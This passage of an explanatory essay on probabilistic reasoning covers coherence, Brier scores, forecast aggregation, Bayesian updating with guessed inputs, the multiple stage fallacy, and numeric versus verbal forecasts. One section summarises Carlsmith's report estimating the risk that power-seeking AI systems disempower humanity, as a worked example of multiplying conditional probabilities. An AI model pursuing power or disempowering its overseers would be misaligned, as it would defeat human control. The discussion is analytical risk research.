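Lower scores are better, so the couple would do better with 45% and 45% whatever the builder does. They can know this without learning anything more about him.

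A graph shows why. Its horizontal axis is the chance of hiring, and its vertical axis is the chance of hiring and finishing on time. The three possible outcomes are the points (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the coherent pairs of probabilities fill the triangle with those corners. The summed Brier score is the squared distance from the couple's point to the outcome that occurs. Their point, (0.4, 0.5), lies just outside the triangle. Moving it to the nearest point of the triangle, (0.45, 0.45), brings it closer to all three corners. Whichever outcome occurs, the score improves by at least the squared length of the move, 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

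De Finetti proved that the same is true of any incoherent set of probabilities, however many claims it covers. But no other set scores better than a coherent one in every case. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, a coherent person expects her own numbers to score better than any others. She couldn't expect that if another set scored better in every case.

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used this kind of result to argue that incoherence is irrational in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* notes that such arguments, unlike betting arguments, appeal only to the value of accuracy and not to the practical results of acting on a belief. The objections about bus fares and absent bookmakers therefore don't apply to them.

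However, they depend on how one measures accuracy. If the couple added up the plain gaps instead of the squared gaps, their original numbers would score 1.1, 1.1 and 0.9 in the three cases. A coherent pair could beat the first score only if its numbers added up to more than 0.9, and the last only if they added up to less than 0.9, so no coherent pair can beat both. Joyce's defenders can answer that the plain gap is a bad measure because it rewards exaggeration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, most such arguments now assume a strictly proper score. Critics respond that strict propriety is defined by what coherent people expect, so requiring it may favour coherence from the start.

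### Which number is wrong

Neither argument shows which of their two numbers the couple should change. Moving both to 45% would improve their score in every case, but so would moving them to 49% and 41%. A change that guarantees a better score also may not be the one they should want. Suppose they have good reason for the 40%, because the builder has told them he is short of money. If they think a second plasterer would give him an 80% chance of finishing on time, the conjunction rule gives 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, for his hiring one and finishing on time. This change would worsen their score to 0.82 if he did both, but it would still be the sensible one because it uses what they know about the builder.

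Coherent numbers can also be much further from the truth than incoherent ones. Someone who gives the two stories 2% and 1% is coherent but scores 1.94 if the builder hires and finishes on time, compared with the couple's 0.61. Ramsey separated a "lesser logic" of consistency from a larger logic for judging whether beliefs fit the world, and Yudkowsky thinks accuracy matters more than consistency.

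Even so, a contradiction shows people that they have something to reconsider, and numbers make contradictions much easier to find. If the couple had told their friend there was "a fair chance" of an on-time finish and their landlord there was "a real chance" of a late one, nobody could have shown a contradiction. Officials' answers to opposite questions added up to 110%, and without those numbers Friedman could not have detected that the officials tended to believe whatever a question proposed.

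Probability estimates can be very inconsistent. In two experiments that David Mandel published in 2005, undergraduates estimated either the overall chance of a terrorist attack or the separate chances of an attack by al-Qaeda and an attack by others. On average, the separate estimates added up to 2.4 times the overall estimate. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect.

### Repairing incoherent forecasts

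In several studies from 1987 to 1994, George Wright and his colleagues found no consistent link between the coherence of people's probabilities and their accuracy. Collins, Mandel and colleagues argue in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (2023) that those studies were too small to detect one. The studies' measures of coherence and accuracy also didn't match, because opposite errors cancelled out in the first but added up in the second. Later studies found a link, and the superforecasters in the Good Judgment Project's tournament were more coherent than other forecasters.

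Researchers have tried to use this link in two ways. One is to move each person's numbers to the nearest coherent set, as in the couple's move to 45% and 45%. The other is to measure each person's incoherence by the size of that move and, when averaging several people's forecasts, give less weight to those who were more incoherent. The second method requires at least two logically related answers from each person, but no record of their past accuracy.

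Predd and colleagues studied groups in which some members contradict themselves and others skip questions in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008). Collins and colleagues report that giving more weight to people whose probabilities were more consistent made group forecasts about sport and the economy more accurate. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011) describes a much larger test, with nearly half a million estimates by about 16,000 people concerning the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting also made those forecasts significantly more accurate than repairing the inconsistencies alone.

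In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski and colleagues, 2013), 58 psychology students judged the probability of four related statements on each of 60 topics. One set said that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that it was one of the two. Adjusting the answers to make them consistent also made them more accurate, and giving more weight to answers that had been more consistent to begin with improved accuracy substantially further. A student who knows it was Armstrong will easily give four consistent answers, so consistency on questions like these is partly a sign of knowledge.

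In 2018 Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested both methods on 50 British intelligence analysts. Each analyst estimated the chances that a detained man belonged to each of four fictional tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's size and how common each of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, was in it. The researchers calculated the correct answers with Bayes' theorem, treating the characteristics as independent.

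The four probabilities should have added up to 100%. Their sum averaged 154% among analysts who worked in their own way and 177% among those who used a standard intelligence technique for comparing hypotheses, although this difference could be due to chance. When the same analysts judged only whether the man came from a friendly tribe or a hostile one, their two probabilities added up to about 100%.

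Making the analysts' probabilities consistent reduced their average error from 23 percentage points to 15, an improvement of about one standard deviation. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points. Giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more consistent was slightly worse than weighting everyone equally.

These gains are less impressive than they look. When the researchers repaired randomly generated answers, the average error fell from 33 points to 21, proportionally about the same improvement. Repair mostly brought numbers that were too high down to a sensible size. It didn't show which tribe was most likely, and the analysts' original rankings of the four had little relation to the correct one. Ignoring all the evidence and giving each tribe 25% would have produced an average error of 13.5 points, less than the typical analyst's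 after repair. Using the tribes' shares of the population as the answer would have produced an average error of 9.5 points, almost matching the repaired average of all 50 analysts' answers.

Collins and colleagues reanalysed six earlier experiments, including the two with Karvetski's students, to find out when weighting by coherence works. They propose that it can help in statistical problems like the analysts' because the right answer depends on following the rules of probability, and in factual questions because coherence is a clue to who knows the answer. But they found that the most extreme weighting, which counts almost nobody except the most coherent people, sometimes made the average less accurate. Weighting also worked less well when the format of the questions made coherence trivial, and a person's coherence on one task poorly predicted their accuracy on others.

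The number of possible answers affects whether people who say "fifty-fifty" because they have no idea are coherent. If a question has two possible answers, they are perfectly coherent and receive full weight. If it has four and they give each one 50%, the total is 200%, and the formula that Mandel and his colleagues used would give them only about 8% of the weight of a coherent person.

### Doing the arithmetic with words

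Contradictions between probability words are hard to fix, and listeners can't reliably calculate with such words either. *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* (Mandel, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments, with 213, 201, 26 and 343 participants. People averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities, given either in words or as exact numbers such as 0.75. Their answers were more coherent and more accurate when they worked with exact numbers. This held for intelligence analysts and other people, whether or not they used a calculator.

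Part of the difficulty is that a probability expressed in words doesn't give a single answer when used in a calculation. If four independent events each have a 75% chance, the chance that all four happen is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. If each is "likely" in the American intelligence agencies' sense of 55–80%, the answer could be anywhere from 9% to 41%. Errors of this kind grow as a calculation gets longer.

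A numerical range such as 0.70 to 0.80 should narrow this to between 24% and 41%. In the largest of the four experiments, however, people given such ranges did no better than people given words. Mandel and colleagues found that exact numbers helped partly because people who received them guessed less and worked out more of the answers in their heads.

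## Multiplying and updating numbers that were guessed

Exact numbers are easier to calculate with, but they are often guesses. The couple, for example, have no records of how often windows like theirs arrive on time. Their arithmetic may still be worth doing, because combining several rough guesses with a correct formula can get closer to the truth than answering the whole question by intuition. It can also end up further away, depending on how large the errors in the guesses are and whether they all push the result in the same direction.

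### A positive screening test

Suppose a woman without symptoms tests positive in breast cancer screening. About 1% of women in her position have the disease, and the test detects 80% of cancers. Her doctor can't remember how often women without cancer test positive and guesses 10%. Of 10,000 such women, 100 have cancer and 80 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 990 test positive too. So 80 of the 1,070 women with positive results have cancer, or about 7.5%.

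If the real rate of false alarms is 5%, the answer rises to 14%, and if it is 20%, the answer falls to 4%. Intuition usually suggests about 80%. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander uses a version of this problem in *If It’s Worth Doing, It’s Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex that defends calculating with guesses, and says that most doctors give the intuitive answer. They may be confusing the chance of a positive test given cancer, which is 80%, with the chance of cancer given a positive test.

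Doctors make similar mistakes with more familiar cases. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports interviews with 414 doctors in Istanbul, who judged six scenarios that included cancer screening, pneumonia and COVID-19. Their estimates were too high whatever the test showed.

Bayes' theorem can also be written in terms of odds, which shows how much error the doctor can tolerate. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. Updating the odds means multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A positive test is 8 times as probable with cancer (80%) as without it (10%), so the odds become 8 to 99, which is the same 7.5% probability as before.

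An answer of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which is about 50 times too high. The doctor's guesses would have to be wrong by a combined factor of 50 for her calculation to be as far off. If she put the base rate at 5% instead of 1% and the false alarm rate at 4% instead of 10%, she would get 51%, which is a poor answer but still better than 80%.

### The case for made-up statistics

Alexander describes a class in which a student refused to say how likely his computer was to break down in the next month, because he would be making the number up. Alexander replies that even a made-up 5% conveys that breakdowns are uncommon, and that it is better than no information even if the real figure is 20%. He admits that this is a low standard. Most people who distrust invented numbers think their ordinary judgement is already better than no information.

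His stronger argument is that ordinary judgement is sometimes wrong by more than a guessed number is likely to be. He suggests that a doctor who has forgotten how common breast cancer is should guess the rate and calculate with it if she expects her guess to be within a factor of ten. He also cites an experiment in which people would pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. Someone who made up a value for one bird and multiplied it by the number of birds would be unlikely to make an error that large.

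This argument depends on knowing that intuition does badly at the task. Researchers have shown that for screening problems. But Yudkowsky objects to invented numbers about whether the Large Hadron Collider will destroy the world, and nobody has a record of intuitive judgements on questions like that. Alexander doesn't want calculation to replace intuition. He warns that a calculation can persuade people to give everything they own to a cult, a mistake intuition is good at avoiding, and he recommends looking at both answers.

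One of Alexander's readers argued in the comments that anybody who makes up numbers has a duty to do a sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation with other plausible inputs to see whether the conclusion changes. Alexander agreed that doing one was better than not. Another reader suggested a simple version, which was to make up the numbers more than once and not rely on the answer if it changes too much.

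Whether a guess is accurate enough depends on the decision. If the doctor only wants to tell her patient that she probably doesn't have cancer, any answer between 4% and 14% will do. If she would recommend a biopsy whenever the chance is above 10%, the guess isn't good enough, because the answer crosses 10% when the rate of false alarms is about 7%. She would then need to look up the actual rate of false alarms.

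### How errors build up in a product

The screening problem has only three inputs, and errors can compound further in longer calculations. Suppose the couple list six tasks that the builder must complete by the end of June and give each one a 92% chance, assuming that he has completed the ones before it. The product is 0.92⁶, or about 61%. If the right figure for each task is 80%, the product should be about 26%. Each of their numbers is 15% too high, which makes the answer 1.15⁶, or about 2.3, times what it should be.

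All six errors in this example lean the same way. If some of the couple's numbers were too high and others too low, the errors would partly cancel. Logarithms make it possible to calculate by how much, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the errors simply add up. Let s be the typical error (the standard deviation) in the logarithm of each factor, n the number of factors, and r the correlation between any two errors. The variance of the sum then contains n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs², so the typical error in the logarithm of the product is

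s × √(n(1 + (n − 1)r))

With s at 0.2, each factor is typically off by about a fifth. For six factors, the formula gives:

| Correlation between errors | Typical error in the logarithm | Typical error as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 3.3 |

Splitting a question into parts, which researchers call decomposition, reduces error only if the figure in the last column is smaller than the error of a direct judgement. If people who judge the whole question at once are typically off by a factor of two, splitting it into six helps when the correlation is below 0.2 and hurts when it is above. (The formula is only approximate for probabilities close to 1, which can't be too low and too high by the same factor.)

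The couple's errors are probably highly correlated, because the same opinion of the builder affects all six numbers. If they like him, they will tend to overrate him on both the plastering and the wiring. They could lower the correlation by asking the window supplier about the windows and the electrician about the wiring, as long as neither just repeats what the builder said.

### Letting a computer do the updating

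In the 1960s the American psychologist Ward Edwards proposed that people should estimate the likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence and a computer should combine their estimates using Bayes' theorem.

His reason was a finding he called conservatism, which is that people change their minds less than the evidence justifies. In a typical experiment, one bag of poker chips is 70% red and 30% blue, and another is the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next, and gets eight reds and four blues. Most people then put the chance that it is the mostly red bag at between 70% and 80%. The right answer is 97%, because each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the four extra reds raise the odds from even to (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1.

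People revise their estimates too little in Edwards's problem and too much in the screening problem, and in both cases the formula gives the right answer. Edwards thought that people understood each chip well enough but made mistakes when they combined the evidence. If he was right, a computer that combined the evidence for them would remove the error. But if people misjudge how strong each piece of evidence is, the computer will multiply their misjudgements together.

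Edwards and three colleagues published a large test of the scheme in 1968, using an imaginary international crisis. The computer calculated odds of 99 to 1 from evidence that produced odds of only about 4½ to 1 in the best of the competing systems, where people did the combining. The scheme therefore overcame people's caution. But higher odds are an improvement only if the evidence supports them, which is hard to tell when the crisis is imaginary.

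Hospitals offered a better test, because surgeons could usually find out what was wrong with the patient. In the early 1970s Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds built a program that used Bayes' theorem to choose among seven causes of sudden abdominal pain. Several researchers at the time hoped that doctors' estimates of the probabilities could replace large surveys of patients. The Leeds team tried both. *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, Hasman's commentary on their work, reports that the program did significantly worse with clinicians' estimates than with frequencies from real patients. Both versions used the same formula, so the difference came from the inputs. In a trial with 304 patients, the version with real frequencies did better than even the most senior clinicians.

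Frequencies counted in one place can also mislead when used in another. Hasman explains that another hospital may receive a different mix of patients, which changes the base rates, and that its doctors may mean different things by the same symptom terms. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases, an amended version in 56% to 62%, and the clinicians in 65%. Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain.

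Yet a study of 16,737 patients in British hospitals had found that diagnostic accuracy rose from 45% to 65% while the program was in use, and that the rate of operations that found nothing wrong halved. The form on which doctors recorded symptoms for the computer may explain the difference. According to Hasman, clinicians appeared to make better diagnoses when they used the form, probably because it led them to collect more of the relevant facts. Preparing the inputs may therefore have helped doctors even where the program's answer was no better than their own.

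A veterinary study, *Bayesian Decision Analysis*, shows that Bayes' theorem can turn similar guesses into very different conclusions. Clinicians who hadn't treated the animal estimated how likely various diagnoses were at the outset, and how likely each finding was under each diagnosis. They all initially thought a foreign body in the gut was the most likely diagnosis, at between 30% and 60%, and their estimates for the findings were often similar. But when Bayes' theorem was applied to each clinician's numbers, one set gave a 59% chance of a stomach infection, another a 92% chance of lymphoma and another a 93% chance of bacterial gastroenteritis. None gave the foreign body more than a 7% chance.

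This is only one case, but the arithmetic is general. Someone who overstates the strength of each of ten findings by half inflates the odds by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which is a bigger error than the one people make when they answer the screening problem by intuition. Combining the clinicians' estimates produced a much less extreme result, with bacterial gastroenteritis at 52% and the foreign body at 31%. A person working alone can't combine several people's estimates, but can be suspicious of a figure like 93% when it comes from multiplying many guesses.

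### Experiments on splitting questions

*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) compared two ways of estimating ten quantities, such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. The study collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people, some of whom estimated a quantity directly while others estimated parts of it that the researchers then multiplied. The table shows the typical error for six of the ten quantities, where an error of 3 means that the estimate was three times the right answer or a third of it.

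| Quantity | Judged directly | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents a year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the United States | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants a year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting a question into parts improved estimates of five of the six quantities that ran into the millions or billions, though for two of them the improvement could have been due to chance. It made estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities, and much worse for the number of Argentine immigrants. One part of that problem was estimating the population of the United States, and people's typical answer was wrong by a factor of two. The other parts were no easier to judge than the total. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that people should split a question only when they are very unsure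 of the whole and surer of the parts.

Splitting the questions also did little to improve people's calibration. Those who answered directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 11% were. Those who split the questions expected 33%, and 9% were.

These were quantities, and an estimate of a quantity can be a hundred times too high, whereas a probability of 40% can't be more than two and a half times too low. Experiments with probabilities have also split questions differently. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions directly and by way of a related event. For the indirect method, they judged how likely the related event was, then how likely the answer was with and without it. The researchers combined the three numbers by the rule of total probability. The combined probabilities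 were more accurate and less extreme than the direct ones, and they changed less when the students answered again later.

Using the rule of total probability has an advantage over multiplying a chain of steps because the rule takes a weighted average, and averaging reduces random error. In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) derived a formula for the random error in an estimate built from parts, based on the characteristics of those parts, so that people can compare it with the error in a direct estimate.

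When the couple estimated by way of the windows, they gave the windows an 80% chance of arriving on time, and the builder a 70% chance of finishing if they did and 20% if they didn't. Suppose each number has an independent error of about 10 percentage points. The error in the 80% adds 5 points to the error in the answer, because on-time windows raise the builder's chance from 20% to 70%. The error in the 70% adds 8 points and the error in the 20% adds 2. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 9.6 points here. A direct guess with an error of 10 points would have been almost as good. If the windows had only an even chance of arriving on time, the combined error would be 8.7 points, a slightly larger improvement over the direct guess.

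### What the list includes

How people divide a question can change the answer even if their arithmetic is correct. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that students, on average, put the chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes at 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. The same unpacking effect appeared in Mandel's questions about terrorism. Tversky and Koehler proposed that people judge a description by the evidence it brings to mind, and that a list of particular causes brings more to mind than "natural causes" does.

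By contrast, people tend to underestimate the probability of things missing from a list. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. Its branches included the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and the last branch covered all other problems. People gave that branch a probability of about 8%. The researchers showed another group the tree with several of the main branches removed. Based on the first group's answers, this group should have given "all other problems" about 47%, but they gave it only 14%. Experienced garage mechanics also adjusted too little for the missing branches.

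If the couple list the windows, the plasterer and the electrician as reasons for a delay, they will probably give too little weight to reasons they haven't listed, such as the builder falling ill or taking on another job. A longer list would raise their estimate, perhaps by too much, and they can't tell from either list how many reasons to include. The builder's record can help because it covers delays of every kind. If he finished six of his last ten jobs on time, the other four were late for some reason, whether or not the couple would have thought of it.

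### The multiple stage fallacy

The more steps someone lists that must all succeed, the lower the final probability tends to be. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver named six stages Trump would have to survive, from "Free-for-all" to "Endgame", and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances together gives about 1.6%.

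Trump won the nomination, but one result can't show that 2% was unreasonable. Yudkowsky, who calls this way of arguing the multiple stage fallacy, grants that a low figure might have been sensible at the time. But he points out that by March 2016 Trump had survived four of the six stages, which by Silver's numbers gave him a 25% chance of surviving the other two. Prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, put that chance at 74%.

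Silver ignored the connection between the stages, as Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* also notes. Suppose there was a one in four chance that Trump had unusually solid support, which would give him a 95% chance of surviving each stage. Otherwise, his chance at each stage was 35%. His overall chance at any single stage is then 50%, as Silver said. But his chance of surviving all six is 0.25 × 0.95⁶ + 0.75 × 0.35⁶, or about 19%, twelve times Silver's figure. If he survives the first four, his support is almost certainly solid, and his chance of surviving the last two is 86%.

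The conjunction rule requires people to judge each stage assuming the earlier ones succeeded. Yudkowsky thinks this is harder than it sounds, even for people who know the rule. To judge the fifth stage, Silver had to imagine how much he would have learned about Trump from four surprising victories, and people seem to change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one.

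People may also list steps that turn out to be unnecessary. According to Arbital, Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a contested party convention, never happened.

Yudkowsky's other objection is that people like to give moderate probabilities, and multiplying enough of them will make anything look unlikely. He estimates that the markets' 74% meant roughly a 90% chance of winning enough delegates and then an 80% chance at the convention. Anyone who had read about overconfidence would have hesitated to say 90%. But if a plan has ten steps and each really has a 90% chance, the plan has a 35% chance of success. Someone who cautiously says 80% for each step gets 11%. Moving every number towards 50%, which improved the scores of Friedman's officials, would make this person's final answer worse, because being underconfident about each step makes them overconfident that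 the plan will fail.

### Whether to list the steps at all

Yudkowsky says he has never used this style of reasoning and advises others not to. The example he criticized most harshly was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's calculation of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that future technology could revive someone whose body or brain had been frozen after death. Kaufman had listed the things that could go wrong and concluded that revival was very unlikely.

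Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier problems not occurring, and had said so in a footnote. He had left out other routes to revival because he thought all of them far less likely than the main one. He conceded that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he had since corrected. He also agreed that it is hard to imagine the early steps succeeding and take in what that would mean, and he considered this a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

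Kaufman still thinks the method is good because it makes people think through what has to happen, which counteracts their tendency to underestimate how long plans take and how often they fail. Businesses use it to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something, and he says their estimates are much better than guesses at the overall rate. But businesses can measure how many people complete each step, which nobody can do for cryonics. He also points out that Yudkowsky offered only two examples, too few to show whether the method usually helps or harms. In a discussion of the dispute, a participant in the Good Judgment Project recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

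The formula for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, so the "fallacy" is in the numbers people put into it. Yudkowsky is right that some of these errors tend to make the product too small, and careful reasoners can make them too. That is a reason to distrust a small product of many moderate guesses, but it doesn't show that an unexplained guess at the answer would be better.

### Six premises about AI

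*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a well-known report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses the same method to estimate the danger from artificial intelligence. Its six premises are roughly that people will be able to build highly capable AI systems that make and carry out plans, that they will have strong incentives to do so, that systems with safe goals will be harder to build than systems with dangerous ones, that some of the dangerous systems will seek power, that these systems will disempower humanity, and that this will be a catastrophe. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the results to get about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070.

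If six equal probabilities multiply to 5%, each is about 61%. The product is sensitive to errors that run in the same direction. If all six numbers should be 15% higher, the product is nearly 12%, and if they should all be 15% lower, it is about 2%. Somebody who gave each premise 80% would get 26%.

Critics have called the estimate a case of the multiple stage fallacy. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, praised the report's reasoning in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure "much too low". Carlsmith later raised his estimate.

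People who suspect that their list of steps is determining the answer can also split the opposite outcome into steps. Suppose someone lists six things that must all go right for humanity to avoid a catastrophe, and gives each of them 61%. The chance of avoiding it is then 5%, so the chance of catastrophe is 95%. If they had instead listed six things that must all happen for the catastrophe to occur, and given each of those 61%, the chance of catastrophe would be 5%. The two estimates are incoherent, but someone who made only one of them might never notice.

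Carlsmith's critics could dispute the estimate in detail because he had stated the steps. Soares went through the report to find where he and Carlsmith disagreed, and Carlsmith answered him point by point. Open Philanthropy also asked its reviewers for their own probabilities, and told them in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that even rough numbers were preferable to words such as "plausible" or "significant risk". If one reviewer gives the third premise 40% and another gives it 90%, while they roughly agree on the rest, they know which premise to argue about, which they couldn't learn from overall estimates of 5% and 12% alone.

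## How being asked for or given a number changes judgement and choice

Open Philanthropy's reviewers might have judged Carlsmith's premises differently if they had answered in words. Being asked for a number can change how people think about a question, and hearing someone else's number can change what they decide to do. In the most direct experiments, stating numbers made people overconfident, while receiving them made people more careful.

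### Answering in numbers or in words

One objection to asking for numbers is that people naturally think about uncertainty in words, and so will make mistakes when they translate their beliefs into percentages. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this by randomly assigning people to answer in percentages or to choose from seven terms, from "remote" to "almost certain". The participants were 208 officials at the US National War College, three quarters of them military officers, and 1,561 Americans recruited online.

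An earlier version of the study, *It Matters Whether Probabilities are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words* (2016), describes 40 questions. Thirty were factual, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Five were forecasts, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would be dead or out of Syria within six months. The researchers did not score the other five because nobody could check the answers. One was whether senior Pakistani intelligence officers had known where Osama bin Laden was hiding.

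The people who used numbers did worse than those who used words. Their average Brier score was 14% higher among the officials and 11% higher online. Among the officials, the gap was 13% on the factual questions alone, so the forecasts don't explain it.

To compare the two groups, the researchers had to turn words into numbers. They divided the scale into seven equal bins, one for each term. For each question, they then worked out the average of all the percentages that fell in a bin, and used that average to score both the word and the percentages. Suppose the people who gave Russia's economy between 57% and 71% averaged 63%. Everyone who had given a number in that range, and everyone who had said "likely", would then score as if they had said 63%. This meant that people who answered in numbers neither gained nor lost from the extra detail. Other ways of converting the answers gave gaps of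 different sizes:

| How the researchers scored the answers | Officials: numbers worse by | Online: numbers worse by |
|---|---|---|
| Average percentage in each bin | 14% | 11% |
| The same, with the logarithmic score | 17% | 15% |
| Midpoint of each bin | 11% | 10% |
| ODNI's 2015 scale | 8% | 5% |
| Everyday meanings from Mosteller and Youtz | 6% | 4% |

Numbers did worse under every method, and none of these gaps is likely to be due to chance. But the last two rows suggest that part of the main result comes from how words were converted to numbers. On a scale of seven equal bins, "almost certain" covers everything above about 86%. Someone who is 90% sure may feel that "almost certain" is too strong and say "very likely" instead, which the researchers would score at around 79%, making that person look more cautious than they were. Friedman and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.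 ODNI's scale reserves "almost certain" for 95% and above, so it fits such a person better, and the gap is smaller.

### Why numbers made people surer

People who used numbers gave more extreme answers. Officials' percentages averaged 26 points away from 50%, while their words, once converted to percentages, averaged 19 points away. Online, the distances were 29 and 22 points. After the researchers adjusted for the way certainty damaged the number users' scores, the rest of the gap disappeared. Skill with numbers, education, age and native language didn't explain it.

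The number users moved away from 50%. Fear of blame might have pushed them towards it instead, because a person who says "65%" can't claim afterwards to have meant something weaker, as a person who says "likely" can.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that a person who is nearly sure starts from 100% and comes down a little, to 95% or 90%. A person choosing from a list of words has to drop from "almost certain" to "very likely" to leave any room for doubt, which is a much bigger step down.

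That drop improves an overconfident person's expected score. In Friedman's large survey of officials, statements they rated at 90% were true 58% of the time. If such an official says "almost certain" and is scored at the bin's midpoint, 93%, the expected Brier score is 0.58 × 0.07² + 0.42 × 0.93², or about 0.37. If the official says "very likely" and is scored at 79%, it improves to about 0.29. But a calibrated person, whose 90% claims come true 90% of the time, would do slightly worse with the weaker term, scoring 0.10 instead of 0.09. The list of words thus crudely corrects for overconfidence, which helps only overconfident people.

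The results by skill fit this account. Leaving out the worst quarter of each sample reduced the gap to 5% among the officials and 3% online. Among people who scored better than the median, the difference was not statistically significant, and the online number users did very slightly better than the word users.

That comparison probably understates the harm of answering in numbers. If using numbers worsened people's scores, some people who would have scored in the top half with words dropped out of it, and the number users who remained were those who had coped well. A fairer test would measure people's skill beforehand, on different questions.

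Still, a consistent push towards certainty when people translate beliefs into numbers is easier to correct than random noise, which training could do little to reduce. Training reduced overconfidence both in the Good Judgment Project and among Friedman's officials. People who use words instead of numbers can't get equally precise feedback, because nobody knows exactly what they meant.

### The later survey of officials

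In four rounds of the survey reported in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman randomly had some officials answer in words, which gave him 13,480 verbal judgements. These officials were clearly overconfident too. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Friedman concludes that his main findings don't depend on whether people answer in words or numbers, which seems at first to contradict the experiment.

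The two results are compatible, because people can be overconfident with both words and numbers, but more so with one of them. The 2025 article doesn't compare the Brier scores of word users and number users, so it doesn't rule out the earlier gap. Some of its figures also suggest greater overconfidence with numbers. Statements that officials called "remote" were true 12% of the time, but statements they rated at 10%, which falls in the same bin, were true 32% of the time. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, compared with 62% for statements rated at 95%.

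These comparisons are rough. The percentages come from all nineteen groups of officials, while the words come from only some, so the questions differed. People may also reserve "remote" for things they think are nearly impossible.

The later survey is also not fully independent of the earlier experiment. It includes National War College classes from 2015 onwards, and the earlier experiment was run there in August 2015, so the same officials are probably in both. The 775 online respondents in the later article also come from the earlier experiment. Together, the studies give good evidence that officials are overconfident in either format, and weaker evidence that numbers make the problem worse by as much as 14%.

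### Estimating before choosing

Many people who state a probability then have to act on it, and stating it may change what they pay attention to. In *The Effect of Explicit Probabilities on Decision Weights*, Erev and Wallsten (1993) had people choose between gambles that depended on events in a video game. Players could judge from the screen how likely each event was. One group only chose, a second estimated the probabilities before choosing, and a third saw the true probabilities in place of the events.

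Both groups with explicit probabilities paid less attention to how much they could win or lose. They became more cautious about gains and took more risks with losses, a pattern psychologists call the reflection effect. Suppose a player can choose between a 60% chance of winning £50, worth £30 on average, and a 40% chance of winning £80, worth £32. Someone who looks mainly at the probabilities takes the 60% chance. If the sums are losses instead, the same person prefers the 40% chance of losing £80, because a loss is less likely. Each choice is £2 worse on average than the alternative.

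The people who made their own estimates also chose gambles with a lower expected profit. Erev, Bornstein and Wallsten (1993) had found the same problem in *The Negative Effect of Probability Assessments on Decision Quality*, where asking people for probabilities drew their attention away from the size of the payoffs.

The couple could make this mistake if they say there is a 60% chance that the builder will finish on time, conclude that he probably will, and give up the flat. But at 60% they should keep it, because having nowhere to live in July would be much worse than paying for another month. A vaguer worry about being homeless might have led them to keep the flat. They can avoid the mistake by writing beside the number what they could lose with each choice.

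### When people would otherwise ignore the chance

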